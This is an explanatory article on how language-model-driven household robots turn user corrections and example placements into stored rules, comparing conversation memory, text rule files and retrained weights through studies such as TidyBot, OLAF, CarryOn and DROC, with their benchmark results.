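# How language-model robots turn user corrections into lasting rules

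## Where a robot can keep what it has been told

Some household robots use a large language model, a neural network that reads and writes text, to turn what a user tells them into written rules to follow later. Such a rule often begins with a correction, something the user says during or after an action to change what the robot does. Suppose a robot loading the dishwasher on Monday picks up a bread knife. "Not that one," the user says, "the handle is wood, wash it by hand." The robot puts the knife by the sink. When it loads the dishwasher again on Friday, the user expects it to leave the knife out without another reminder. It should probably leave out a wooden spatula too, although nobody has mentioned one.

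Whether a robot follows a correction days later depends on where the correction is kept. It may stay only in the conversation and be lost when the conversation ends. Software may write it into a file that the robot reads before each task, or someone may use it to retrain one of the robot's neural networks. These places differ in how long they hold a correction, whether the user can read it there, and how easily the user can take it back.

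### The parts of the robot

A language model answers using its weights, which are numbers fixed by training, and its context window, which is the limited amount of text (and, in many models, images) that software gives it for that answer. Answering does not change the weights, so a correction made on Monday has no effect on Friday unless software puts the correction, or a note of it, back into the context window. *LogLook* (2026), a study of memory for robots, makes the same point about a single episode, which is one task or session from the user's request to its end. Within an episode, the model gets information about earlier steps only through the memory that software supplies. Models read text and images in small units called tokens, and every extra image adds more of them, so including the robot's whole past in every decision soon requires a lot of computation.

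In a robot, the language model usually serves as the planner, which divides a request into steps the robot can carry out. The steps use skills such as driving to the sink, opening a drawer or grasping a cup. Engineers program some skills by hand, and neural networks learn others from demonstrations. Roboticists use the word "policy" for a learned mapping from what the robot senses to how it moves. A vision-language-action model is a neural-network policy that maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. The survey *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also describes a more modular design, in which a language model picks an intermediate target, such as a grasp point, and a conventional motion planner works out the joint movements.

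Designers stack these parts in different ways. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement for humanoid robots, in which a language model that also reads images sits on top, a vision-language-action model turns its decisions into commands, and a controller coordinates the body. The paper's own humanoid has no vision-language-action model; its language model directly calls skills for walking, picking and opening drawers. PHILIA, the household system in *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026), divides the work by speed. A slow layer handles conversation, planning and memory and also holds the user's preferences, while perception and motor control run fast on the robot itself.

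A planner can act on a correction about what the robot should do, such as "Wash it by hand." But it may have no way to pass on a correction about how the arm moves, such as "Grip it lower," if the only instruction it can give is "pick up the knife."

In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps the weights of its vision-language-action model fixed. While the user's profile listed a vegetarian diet, the request "Make me a sandwich" produced a plan of toast, lettuce, toast. After the user announced a change of diet, the same request produced toast, ham, lettuce, toast. The plan changed because the planner read different text, while the network that moves the arm stayed the same.

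### The conversation

Leaving a correction in the conversation requires no extra mechanism, because the words are already in the planner's context window, and the user can reverse it with another sentence. This is the right place for many requests. The language model in CarryOn has written instructions to store only facts that will still be true in future sessions, with "I don't want meat today" as an example of what to leave out. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user called Bob mentions that he takes his charger everywhere, even to the gym, and that he has to leave by five that day. The system stores the charger habit but not the departure time.

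A correction kept only in the conversation is lost when the conversation ends. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) criticized the language-driven robots of the time for this problem. They followed a spoken correction but later repeated the mistake, so the user had to keep correcting them indefinitely.

### A file that the planner reads

A standing rule is a stored statement that the robot is meant to apply later without a reminder. The rule store is the file or database that holds these statements between sessions. CarryOn's rule store for preferences is a set of plain text files, one per user, with lines such as "diet: vegetarian; does not eat meat". Anyone who can open the file can read the line, and deleting it removes the preference from what the planner reads next time.

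To test persistence, Wang and colleagues told the robot a sandwich preference, restarted the program, and then asked for a sandwich without giving details. The planner issued all 24 steps correctly, the same score as when the request spelled out the recipe. After another conversation that revised the diet, it got 20 of 24 right. These are small numbers from one kitchen task, and they count the planner's steps rather than finished sandwiches. The lower score after the revision still matters, because a text store works only if the language model records the preference correctly and then acts on it.

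A robot can store a lasting, readable correction without a large language model. *Do this instead* (Thierauf, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that has learned to pass a knife by moving it straight forward, wherever the person's hand is. The instructor tells it to "replace move the knife forward with move the knife toward me" the next time it passes the knife. The robot's stored script for the action then contains the direction "towards(Partner)" instead of "forward". This method is precise but demanding, because the user has to name the script, the faulty step and the replacement.

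Sunday, an American robot company, collects some preferences through an app. 周 (2026) reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Sunday's Memo robot handled 1,860 items of laundry in 20 homes in autumn 2026. Families used the app to set how Memo should sort more than 20 types of clothing into four piles, which they could define themselves. The robot's model takes these settings as input, so it needs no retraining. Settings in an app are easy to read and reverse, but they cover only what the designers foresaw, and few designers would think to add one for wooden handles.

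### The network's weights

OLAF, Liu and colleagues' system, stores the correction in the network that moves the arm. The user watches the robot attempt a task, stops it when it goes wrong, and types what it should have done. People take a second or two to notice a mistake, so the software assumes the fault lies in the last stretch of movement before the stop. It gives GPT-4, the language model used in the experiments, the user's sentence, the numerical positions of the gripper and the object, and a list of simple candidate movements, such as a little to the left or a turn of the wrist. GPT-4 picks the movement that best fits the sentence. The software adds that movement to the robot's actions throughout the faulty stretch, then retrains the network to imitate the amended recordings and the original human demonstrations. Each simulated task used 50 demonstrations and 100 runs with corrections,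 and each task on a real arm used 40 and 80.

Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 20.0% in success rate over a policy trained on the same runs without GPT-4's amendments. This is a fairer test than a comparison with the robot before anyone had corrected it. With typed corrections alone, the gain averaged 17.8 percentage points over four simulated tasks, ranging from 7.2 points on a threading task to 35.0 on a coffee machine task. On the real arm, where a person could also take over and steer, success rose from 35.3% to 73.5% on one task and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another, with 34 trials of each.

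Roughly half of the gain seen with detailed corrections came from GPT-4's own choice of how to do the task. In a further test, Liu and colleagues removed the correction from GPT-4's input and let it choose a movement from the task and the positions alone. Averaged over the four simulated tasks, this version beat the comparison policy by about 9 points. Detailed corrections, which named a direction, added about 8 more points, while brief ones such as "move closer to the cup" added about 2.

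A correction trained into the model's weights persists without any file, and Liu and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this to stored text. The first is context. "Move to the left" is good advice only when the target is on the left, and a robot that followed the stored sentence literally would go left every time, whereas training ties the movement to what the camera saw. The second is speed, since a policy of this kind responds in under a tenth of a second, while a query to a language model took one to five seconds in 2023. The argument about context is a good one for corrections of movement, but it is much weaker for a rule like "wash wooden handles by hand", which includes its own conditions and stays true wherever the knife is.

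Corrections stored in the weights are hard to inspect and hard to undo. Nobody can open the network and find the sentence about the tomato sauce or the cup. If a family buys a new knife and an old correction no longer applies, an engineer would have to either restore an earlier copy of the weights, which also erases whatever the robot has learned since, or remove the amended runs from the training data and train again.

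### Preferences before language models

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods for teaching robots where household objects go that were developed well before language models could help. One required a person to specify a location for every object, by pointing or by drawing up a target layout, which is tedious. Another averaged over many users to learn where things generally go, so it gave every household the same answer. Neither suits a user who keeps shirts on a shelf when most people keep them in a drawer.

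Collaborative filtering was an attempt to get personal answers from limited information. Shops and film services use it to make recommendations: it predicts what one person will like from the choices of people with similar tastes. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied it to toys in boxes and groceries on shelves, using surveys of more than 1,200 people. Their system works with pairs of objects. A rating of 1 means that a user wants the two objects in the same container, and 0 means that the user wants them apart. Nobody rates every pair, so the system estimates the missing rating of pair *i* by user *j* as

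r̂ᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ

Here μ is the average of all known ratings, bᵢ is the pair's overall popularity, which is high for salt and pepper and low for candy and vinegar, and bⱼ is the user's tendency to give high or low ratings. The last term represents individual taste. It combines a short list of numbers for the pair, sᵢ, with a short list for the user, tⱼ, and the system learns both lists by minimizing its error on the known ratings. People who group things by shape get different numbers from people who group them by function. Once the system has an estimate for every pair, it divides the objects among the available shelves to satisfy the ratings as far as possible.

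A robot with this method can guess a newcomer's arrangement after seeing where they have put a few objects. But it first needs the survey of other people, and it stores what it learns about the newcomer as a list of numbers that, like a network's weights, a reader can't interpret. TidyBot doesn't need a survey, because a language model reads a few example placements (statements of where one object belongs, such as "yellow shirt, drawer") and writes a general rule in plain words.

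### The life of a standing rule

A written rule has to go through several steps between Monday and Friday, and a few more to stay useful after that.

1. Extraction: a language model reads the correction, or the history around it, and writes what the robot should keep, perhaps "Wash wooden-handled utensils by hand."
2. Storage: software puts the sentence into the rule store, ideally with a note of who said it and when.
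3. Retrieval: before Friday's task, software selects stored entries and places them before the planner. CarryOn does no selecting and shows the planner every user's file on every request, which is an option while the files are short.
4. Application: the planner changes its plan, and the knife goes to the sink.
5. Revision: the user changes their mind, and the entry has to change too. In CarryOn, a new value replaces the old one under the same label.
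6. Deletion: the user withdraws the rule, and software removes the entry.

Extraction also has to determine the rule's scope, meaning the objects, people, times and conditions it applies to. Monday's correction leaves most of that open. It might cover this one knife, everything with a wooden handle, or everything wooden in the kitchen, including the salad bowl. It might or might not apply when a housemate who cares less about knives asks the robot to clear up. CarryOn instructs its planner to apply only the entries of the person making the request. When Wang and colleagues stored the habits of two users and had one of them ask for help packing a bag, the planner got 16 of 18 steps right, compared with 16 of 16 in the test without a second profile. That two-step difference is too small to show much about how often the planner applies one user's rules to another's requests.

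"Wash wooden-handled utensils by hand" is a summary. The raw record is the original examples, words or observations, which here means what the user said and the knife they were referring to. The summary is shorter, and it gives the robot guidance when it reaches the spatula, while the record covers only the knife. But a person or program needs the record to check the summary and write a better one, because nobody can recover the user's words from the summary.

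*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026) used simulated households to compare language-model memories that kept only written summaries with memories that could also read the raw history of where the robot had seen each object. The summaries contained less information than the history, and a model that could read the history did no better when it also wrote summaries. A raw record is easier to use for finding a laptop than for loading the dishwasher, because a log of past sightings may already contain the right room, while Monday's remark about the knife does not mention a spatula.

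## General rules from a few example placements

TidyBot, which Wu and colleagues built in 2023, is a robot with one arm on a wheeled base. It picks things up off the floor and puts them away, following a rule that a language model has written from the user's example placements. This is a simple form of extraction because the user gives all the examples at once, in writing, and the model summarizes them once. Researchers who build tidying robots still compare their work with TidyBot.

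### From typed examples to a moving arm

In one example, a user keeps a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. TidyBot's software writes these placements out as Python code. One line lists the four garments, and another lists the two receptacles, Wu and colleagues' word for drawers, shelves, boxes and anything else that holds objects. Four more lines give the placements, in the form `pick_and_place("yellow shirt", "drawer")`. The last line is an unfinished comment containing only "Summary:". A language model continues whatever text it receives, and here it completed the comment with "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet."

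Wu and colleagues chose this format because language models are trained on a lot of code, and because ordinary software can easily extract the answers. The prompt contains a few solved cases before the user's examples, the same for every user, to show the model what kind of summary to write. In one of them, yoga pants and Nike shorts go in the hamper, while a wool sweater and black jeans go on the bed. The summary for this case is that athletic clothes go in the hamper and other clothes go on the bed.

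The model then applies the rule to a second prompt, which contains the summary, the two receptacles and a list of new garments. It fills in the commands: black socks to the closet, white shirt to the drawer, navy socks to the closet, beige shirt to the drawer. The user's four examples are not in this prompt, so the model can't go back to them if the summary left something out. The examples also fit other rules, such as "dark shirts in the closet, everything else in the drawer", which would put the black socks in the drawer.

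A real robot has no list of the objects on the floor, so TidyBot has the language model extract categories from its own summary, here "light-colored clothing" and "dark-colored clothing". These become the only labels available to CLIP, a neural network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The language model then assigns each category a receptacle and a movement, either placing or tossing. It chooses the movement using a second rule, which it writes in the same way from examples of how the user wants objects handled.

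To tidy a room, the robot repeats one routine until the floor is clear. Overhead cameras find the nearest object, and the robot drives up and photographs it. CLIP picks the category that best matches the photograph. The robot then grasps the object, drives to the receptacle for that category, and places or tosses it inside. The language model only has to match "light-colored clothing" with "drawer", because CLIP classifies a beige shirt as light-colored or not from its photograph.

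### Tests on written scenarios

Most of the evidence for the method comes from a text-only benchmark that involves no robot. Wu and colleagues wrote 96 scenarios, 24 each for living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles. Each receptacle has two "seen" objects, whose places the model learns from the examples, and two "unseen" ones, whose places it has to infer, for a total of 672 seen and 672 unseen placements. The score is the share of objects the model assigns to the right receptacle, averaged over scenarios.

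The scenarios follow several sorting criteria, and one scenario can involve more than one of them:

- Category: clothes here, toys there.
- Attribute: plastic items here, metal items there.
- Function: winter clothes here, summer clothes there.
- Subcategory: shirts on the sofa, other clothes in the closet.
- Multiple categories: books and toys together on the shelf.

Wu and colleagues compared summarization with four alternatives. In one, the same language model was given the same examples but placed the new objects directly, without writing a summary. The other three put each new object where the most similar example had gone, but each measured similarity differently. One counted the steps between two words in WordNet, a hand-built network of word meanings. The other two used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that related texts get similar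 numbers. One took its embeddings from the language model RoBERTa and the other from the text half of CLIP.

| Accuracy on unseen objects | All | Category | Attribute | Function | Subcategory | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 91.2% | 91.0% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| CLIP embeddings | 83.7% | 84.6% | 79.8% | 85.5% | 84.7% | 87.9% |
| Examples without a summary | 78.5% | 80.1% | 72.7% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 81.5% |
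| RoBERTa embeddings | 77.8% | 78.6% | 75.5% | 71.8% | 71.7% | 87.5% |
| WordNet | 67.5% | 69.1% | 59.8% | 61.4% | 71.3% | 74.1% |
| Number of scenarios | 96 | 86 | 27 | 24 | 31 | 17 |

Sorting by category plays a part in 86 of the 96 scenarios, which helps explain why grouping similar things works as well as it does. But a fixed similarity measure can't change with the user. Dress pants resemble sweatpants, and the CLIP embeddings put them together even when the user was separating formal clothes from casual ones. A written rule can specify the kind of similarity the user cares about. Summarization did worst on attributes such as material, but it still beat every alternative there.

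The comparison with the unsummarized examples is the most useful because the model and the information were the same and only the summary differed. Adding the summary improved the results by 12.7 percentage points overall and by 18.2 on scenarios that sort by function. In the four-garment case, the model without a summary sent the black and navy socks to the drawer and the beige shirt to the closet, which is a sensible way to store clothes but ignores this user's sorting by color. Across the benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that the model's placements without a summary were generally sensible but often didn't match the user's preferences.

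They connect the gain to a broader finding that language models answer better when they first write out intermediate steps. If that is the explanation, the benefit comes from writing a summary before answering, and a robot could get it without storing the summary, by keeping the examples and having the model write a fresh rule each time. Many newer models already reason at length before they answer, so the gain may well be smaller today.

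### Where the errors come from

Wu and colleagues also ran the benchmark without examples, and the model placed 45.6% of unseen objects correctly using only common sense. Random choice would get between 20% and 50%, depending on the number of receptacles, so the benchmark tests personal preferences. When a person wrote the summary for the model to apply, accuracy on unseen objects rose to 97.5%.

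The scores on seen objects are more surprising. With the model's own summaries, only 91.8% of them went in the right place, even though the user had explicitly stated where each one belonged and the model had summarized those same examples. A plain list of the examples would score 100%, so the model lost about one placement in twelve by turning the list into a rule.

Accuracy was nearly the same on seen objects (91.8%) and unseen ones (91.2%), so extending the rule to new objects added almost no errors. Most of the errors came from how the model wrote the rule. With human summaries, accuracy on seen objects was 97.1%, which suggests that applying a rule, or reducing a scenario to a sentence, loses about 3 points. The model's weaker summaries account for the other 5 or 6.

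Some of this loss looks avoidable. If the robot keeps the examples, software can look for an exact match before consulting the rule, so a yellow shirt always goes where the user said. Software can also test each new rule on the examples behind it and ask the model for a new rule if it gets any of them wrong. TidyBot does neither. Testing a rule on its examples requires nothing more from the user, but a rule that passes can still be wrong about other objects.

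Wu and colleagues describe two kinds of error in the summaries. In the more common one, the model listed the example objects instead of naming a category. "Put the yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer" is accurate but doesn't cover a beige shirt. In the other, the model merged receptacles, turning "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers", so the rule no longer specified which drawer to use.

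Older models were especially prone to listing the examples in their summaries. The main results come from text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Its predecessor, text-davinci-002, scored 84.1% on seen objects but only 75.7% on unseen ones, as expected when a summary repeats its examples. A version trained for code scored 88.6% on seen objects and 83.2% on unseen ones. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 84.6% and 75.7%, even though it beat text-davinci-003 when both relied only on common sense (49.6% against 45.6%). PaLM had the most trouble in scenarios with many receptacles. Knowing where things usually go and writing a good rule for one person seem to be fairly separate abilities.

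### What people made of the placements

Forty people, all affiliated with the researchers' institutions, compared summarization with CLIP embeddings, the strongest alternative. For each of 24 scenarios, each person saw the example placements and chose which of two sets of new placements fitted them better, without knowing which method had produced which. Over 960 judgments, they preferred summarization 46.9% of the time and CLIP embeddings 19.1%, with no preference in 34.1%. Some of those ties were scenarios where both methods gave identical answers, which the researchers counted as ties without asking. Excluding ties, 71% of judgments favored summarization. Its lead was widest on scenarios that sort by function, at 60.0% to 11.2%.

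The participants also gave the benchmark some support. They chose the method closer to its official answers 82.2% of the time, or 95.4% counting ties as agreement. But they were judging invented preferences from a few written examples. They hadn't lived with the robot, and the clothes weren't theirs, so the study can't show whether people would be happy with a rule a model wrote for their own closet.

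### On the robot

Wu and colleagues then tested the robot in eight scenarios in a real room. Each scenario had 10 objects that were not among the examples, and the robot did each scenario three times, for a total of 240 objects. It put 85.0% of them in the right receptacle, taking 15 to 20 seconds per object.

An object ends up in the right place only if every stage works. The overhead cameras located 92.5% of the objects. CLIP put 95.5% of those in the right category. Given the category, the language model chose the right receptacle and movement every time, and the arm carried out the movement for 96.2% of the located objects. Multiplied together, these rates account for the overall result:

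0.925 × 0.955 × 1.00 × 0.962 ≈ 0.85

In round numbers, the robot failed on 36 objects: the cameras missed 18, CLIP misjudged about 10, and the arm fumbled about 8.

None of the failures came from the rules, but the 100% is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only eight scenarios, each with one set of preferences. A model that sometimes writes bad summaries can easily write eight good ones. The rules were also very easy to apply in the robot tests. If the summary puts snacks in the plastic box and the category is "snack", the model has little to do but copy the answer.

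The summaries also helped the robot recognize objects. Wu and colleagues reran CLIP on the 222 close-up photographs from the trials, using different lists of labels. CLIP was right 95.5% of the time with the summarized categories, 70.7% with the names of the 10 objects in the scenario, and 52.3% with the object names from all the scenarios. Two other vision models did worse than CLIP but showed the same pattern. Choosing among two to five broad categories is easier than choosing among 10 or 65 specific names, and fruit and clothing look less alike than an apple and an orange do. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since calling an apple an orange counts as a mistake even when both belong in the fruit box. But the robot only needs to know which box an object goes in, and using categories means nobody has to list every object on the floor.

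A robot that uses the words of the rule as camera labels may have trouble recognizing some categories. Wu and colleagues mention preferences such as putting light objects in one place and heavy objects in another. A language model can apply that rule to a list of names, but weight is hard to judge from a photograph. "Other clothes" works as a category in a written rule but is probably a bad label for CLIP, which matches pictures to words by resemblance. CLIP also had trouble treating a phrase as a unit, so it could match "white socks" to almost anything white. The written benchmark can't reveal such problems because it contains no images.

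The room was fairly easy to work in. The software knew in advance where every receptacle was, the robot grasped everything from above with hand-programmed movements, and the floor was clear enough to drive across.

The language model wrote every rule once, from a single batch of typed examples. Nobody corrected the robot halfway through, changed their mind, or added another example a week later. The trials therefore give no evidence about how a robot that learns from corrections should fit a new example into an old rule, or about what happens to rules that build up over weeks. In the benchmark, the model also had two examples for every receptacle, whereas someone who tells a robot not to put the bread knife in the dishwasher gives it only one.

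### Later results

The 91.2% is a 2023 result from a model that much stronger ones have since replaced, so it doesn't indicate what a current model would score. Later work has reused the benchmark, but mostly to test something other than writing rules. *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024) reports 91.4%, against 90.7% for TidyBot under a different way of averaging. Its method uses a language model to work out what each receptacle is for, with the example placements as clues. It writes no rule for the user, so a method can evidently score this high without an explicit rule.

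In *From Templates to Natural Language*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) gave newer open models the human-written summaries and tested only whether they could apply them, which is half of the task. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model trained for programming, scored 0.82 on unseen objects, and 0.95 after extra training on a different task, arranging shapes on a grid. Several other models, including the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, scored zero before any extra training. A model of that size can probably match socks with a laundry basket, so it more likely scored zero because it gave answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't use, a problem the same models often had on the grid task.

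A rule that puts an object in "the drawer" is easy to apply because it requires no geometry. *Set It Up* (2025), a study of how to arrange objects in exact positions, adapted TidyBot's summarizing step for comparison. The adapted version received a sketch and a library of spatial relations for writing the rules, then the table layout and each object's size for applying them.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTidy*, built a larger benchmark with 500 simulated household scenes and, as in TidyBot's, two examples per container. Their own method scored 92.7% without examples and 94.6% with them. TidyBot's method scored 90.7% without examples and 85.7% with them, and the whole drop came from bedrooms, where its score fell from 89.3% to 71.9%. These scores are a poor measure of how well a method learns personal preferences, because a method that places nine objects in ten correctly before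 hearing anything about the user is mostly using common sense. On the older benchmark, common sense alone scored only 45.6%. Sun and colleagues also accept several containers for some objects, based on general criteria such as safety and hygiene.

The most informative successor, *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025), uses arrangements by real people. Each of 72 online workers was shown a picture of one piece of furniture, such as a pantry, a fridge or a display shelf, and arranged six sets of household objects on it. The benchmark, PARSEC, hides some or all of the objects in one arrangement, and the system being tested has to predict where the worker put them. A version of TidyBot running on GPT-4, a stronger model than the original's, placed 44% of the hidden objects correctly.

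Several things contribute to the low score. This version wrote its rule from one arrangement picked at random, although five were available, and ignored what was already on the shelves. Many shelves were identical, so a method could group the objects correctly but lose the points by choosing the wrong one of two matching shelves. The preferences were also harder to summarize. People could state the preferences in TidyBot's benchmark in a sentence, as the 97.5% for human summaries shows. Real users were less consistent. One put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions before settling on the shelf with the bread, to keep the sandwich things together.

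Ramachandruni and Chernova's system, ContextSortLM, raised the score to 59% with the same GPT-4 model. It writes rules for each earlier arrangement much as TidyBot does, then combines them into a structured list that allows several acceptable places for one kind of object. It also gives the model the current contents of the shelves. Another system that used the same information but described the user's preferences in ordinary prose got 53%, so allowing several acceptable places seems to have helped. Collaborative filtering, an older method, got 28%.

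Another 108 people judged a sample of the results. Depending on the type of furniture, 21% to 27% of them said the TidyBot version matched the user's preferences perfectly, compared with 38% to 61% for ContextSortLM. When they ranked the systems, however, few of the differences were statistically significant, which suggests that people tolerate considerable variation in where things go.

The items already on a shelf can replace the typed examples. In *OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a robot labels the items it sees with attributes such as contents and packaging type. A language model then infers how the shelf is organized and ranks the places for a new item, without the user stating any preferences.

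This kind of accuracy may not require a language model. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, trained a separate, very small neural network for each PARSEC user on that user's five earlier arrangements. Each network learns a list of numbers for every object and surface. This approach scored 59%, the same as ContextSortLM. Their full system uses a language model only when the probabilities of the network's two best guesses are less than 0.15 apart. That happened for 23% of objects and raised the score to 61%. The comparison reuses ContextSortLM's original GPT-4 answers, so a current language model might do better.

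For a user who has already shown the robot five complete arrangements, a written rule is not clearly more accurate than a list of numbers. But the user can read the rule, and it can cover an object that the robot has never handled. The small network learns only from one user's history, so it has learned nothing about objects that never appeared there.

Collin and Ayub also tested whether a system could tell when to leave an object alone, using invented households in which some objects don't belong on any of the available furniture. A language model generated the households' preferences, and every system did poorly. ContextSortLM, here running on Llama 3.3 70B, correctly left 22% of such objects unplaced, compared with 56% for the small network, but it was better at placing the rest (30% compared with 17%). TidyBot can't leave an object alone, because CLIP has to choose one of the rule's categories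 for every object on the floor, including a book that someone has put down for a minute.

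## From a spoken correction to a stored entry

An example placement such as "yellow shirt, drawer" names an object and a place, so it can be understood on its own, even a week later. A correction is usually part of a conversation, and its meaning can depend on what the robot was doing and what the user said a moment earlier. Often the words also don't indicate how long the user wants the correction to apply.

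*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much a correction can leave out. A user asks a one-armed robot to put the scissors in the top drawer. The robot reaches for the scissors while the drawer is still shut, so the user tells it to open the drawer first. The robot then misses the handle, and the user says, "Move a little bit to the right," and then, "a bit more." The first correction makes sense only to someone who knows the robot's plan. The second depends on whose right the user means. The third gives neither a direction nor a distance, so the robot needs a record of its last movement to interpret it. Storing the words "a bit more" would not help on a later task. The robot should instead store the position where the gripper caught the handle, which the user never put into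 words.

A correction such as "not today" is clear, and the robot should act on it at once but not store it as a rule. If a user skips the ham one Tuesday and the software records "does not eat meat", the robot will leave out the ham on Wednesday too, and the user may not know why.

### Working out what a correction refers to

Zha and colleagues' system, DROC (Distillation and Retrieval of Online Corrections), uses GPT-4 for all its language tasks and controls a single arm at a table. One prompt has GPT-4 plan the task, and another has it write a short program for each step. The program for opening a drawer, for example, finds the handle, closes the gripper on it and pulls back by a set distance. The user can interrupt the robot at any time.

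After an interruption, GPT-4 classifies the correction as being about the plan or about a skill. "Open the drawer first" is about the plan, so the software prompts GPT-4 for a new plan, giving it the correction, the current step and the original plan. "Move a little bit to the right" is about the skill, so GPT-4 writes new code for the movement. DROC can handle both because the same model writes the plan and the programs that carry it out.

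A correction to a skill often depends on earlier events, but Zha and colleagues chose not to give GPT-4 the whole history, because a long transcript can bury the part that matters. Instead, GPT-4 sees only the correction and chooses what it depends on:

- the last interaction, as with "Keep going";
- the initial interaction, as with "Now you can continue";
- nothing earlier, as with "Move right a little bit".

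The software then looks up that part of the history and adds it to the prompt for the new code. This works because the wording usually shows that there is an earlier event to look up, even when it doesn't show which one.

Directions and distances need interpretation too. Zha and colleagues noticed that people tend to give directions relative to the object, so "move forward a bit" while the robot is opening a drawer means toward the drawer. DROC gives GPT-4 geometric facts about the object, such as which way its front faces, and GPT-4 uses them to work out the direction. It also scales vague distances to the size of the object, so "a little bit" is a smaller movement for a cup than for a cabinet.

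### What DROC extracts

DROC extracts knowledge only after the robot has finished a step or corrected its plan, so the history includes the outcome as well as the user's remarks. It prompts GPT-4 to name the kinds of knowledge that would help with similar tasks, then find their values in the history. For a drawer, the kinds might be the grasp position and the pull distance, and the values would be the numbers that worked. "A little bit to the right" and "a bit more" thus become a single gripper position. GPT-4 also writes the corrected plan or code and updates its notes on the objects, for example from "top drawer" to "top drawer (open)".

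Plans and skills have separate extraction prompts, which produce several kinds of entry:

| Source | Kind of entry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Constraint on the task | The scissors can't go in a full drawer |
| Plan | Constraint on the robot | The robot can grasp only one thing at a time |
| Plan | User preference | The user prefers milk to Coke |
| Skill | Task parameter | Gripper pose, pull distance |
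| Skill | Object information | Label, appearance |

DROC saves each entry under the name of the task that produced it. This suits a pull distance, which the robot will need the next time it opens a drawer, but is awkward for a preference that applies to several tasks. If the user explains during "put the scissors in the drawer" that stationery goes in the white drawer, the robot also needs that information when the user later says "clean the table". Zha and colleagues therefore make constraints on the robot and user preferences available for every task. DROC retrieves other entries based on the task and sometimes on what the object looks like.

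The entries also differ in how long they stay true. A one-armed robot can only ever handle one object at a time, but "the white shelf is full", a fact DROC extracted in the tests, stops being true when someone removes a book. A preference belongs to one person and may change. DROC prompts the model to extract what would be useful in similar tasks, but not to record how long it will remain true or whose preference it is. That was enough for short experiments with one user at a time, but a household robot would need those details too.

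### Counting corrections

Zha and colleagues judge a robot by how often the user has to correct it. If Jₖ is the number of corrections during task *k*, the average over *N* tasks is

J̄ = (1/N) Σ Jₖ

Suppose a user corrects a robot three times while it opens its first drawer, once on the second and not at all on the third. The average is (3 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 1.3 corrections per drawer. A robot that forgot everything between tasks and needed three corrections each time would average 3. The average shows whether teaching the robot once saves effort later, which is what a user would notice. But it is a weak measure of the quality of the stored entries, because a robot can do the right thing despite a badly worded entry, and the count also falls when a user lets a small mistake pass.

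To test corrections to plans, Zha and colleagues designed seven pairs of tasks and ran each pair three times. The robot received corrections on the first task, and the researchers counted how many it still needed on the second. In one pair, the first task was putting shoes on a rack and the second was sorting clothes onto a shelf, with the rule that clothing of the same type goes together. The comparison system responded to corrections in the same way but extracted nothing from them and only retrieved the saved plan from the first task.

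| Corrections needed on the second task | DROC | Replaying saved plans |
|---|---|---|
| Applying common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| Remembering facts about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Knowing which plans are feasible | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Following the user's preferences | 0.5 | 1 |

Extraction helped most with common sense, probably because a list of movements for shoes is little use for shirts, while a sentence about keeping similar clothes together applies to both. With preferences, it halved the number of corrections, but users still had to give an average of one for every two tests. An old plan can mislead a planner, and the table has no results for a robot without memory, so some of DROC's advantage may come from avoiding bad plans rather than from having good rules.

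Separate tests covered corrections to skills, such as opening drawers and hanging cups on a rack. The robot did most of these tasks three times with different objects or positions. In the first round, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, an earlier system in which a language model writes robot programs and treats every correction as a new instruction. DROC hadn't stored anything yet, so this advantage must have come from understanding the corrections better. After two rounds, DROC needed few corrections or none. Knowledge stored from putting scissors in a drawer also reduced the number of corrections needed to do the same with tape.

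Three of the authors acted as the users in the skill tests, and one person gave all the corrections within each task to keep them consistent. They knew how the system sorted corrections and probably knew which phrases it handled well. They also decided when a grasp was bad enough to correct, which could affect the results because the tests counted corrections. The tests show that the method can work with cooperative experts, but not how many corrections a newcomer would need.

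### Rewriting the episode instead of writing a rule

*Incremental Learning of Humanoid Robot Behavior from Natural Interaction & Large Language Models* (Bärmann, Kartmann and colleagues, 2023) describes work with a humanoid robot called ARMAR-6 at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. GPT-4 controls the robot by writing Python commands, and it receives the result of each command before writing the next. The robot's memory contains transcripts of earlier interactions, with the user's words, the commands and their results. The researchers wrote the first transcripts by hand. For each new request, software finds the transcripts with the most similar requests and gives them to GPT-4 as examples to follow.

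When a user asks the robot to do better next time, GPT-4 calls `learn_from_interaction()`. The function sends the transcript to a second language model, which describes the problem in a sentence, explains what the robot should do next time, and writes an improved transcript of the episode. The software adds the improved transcript to the memory.

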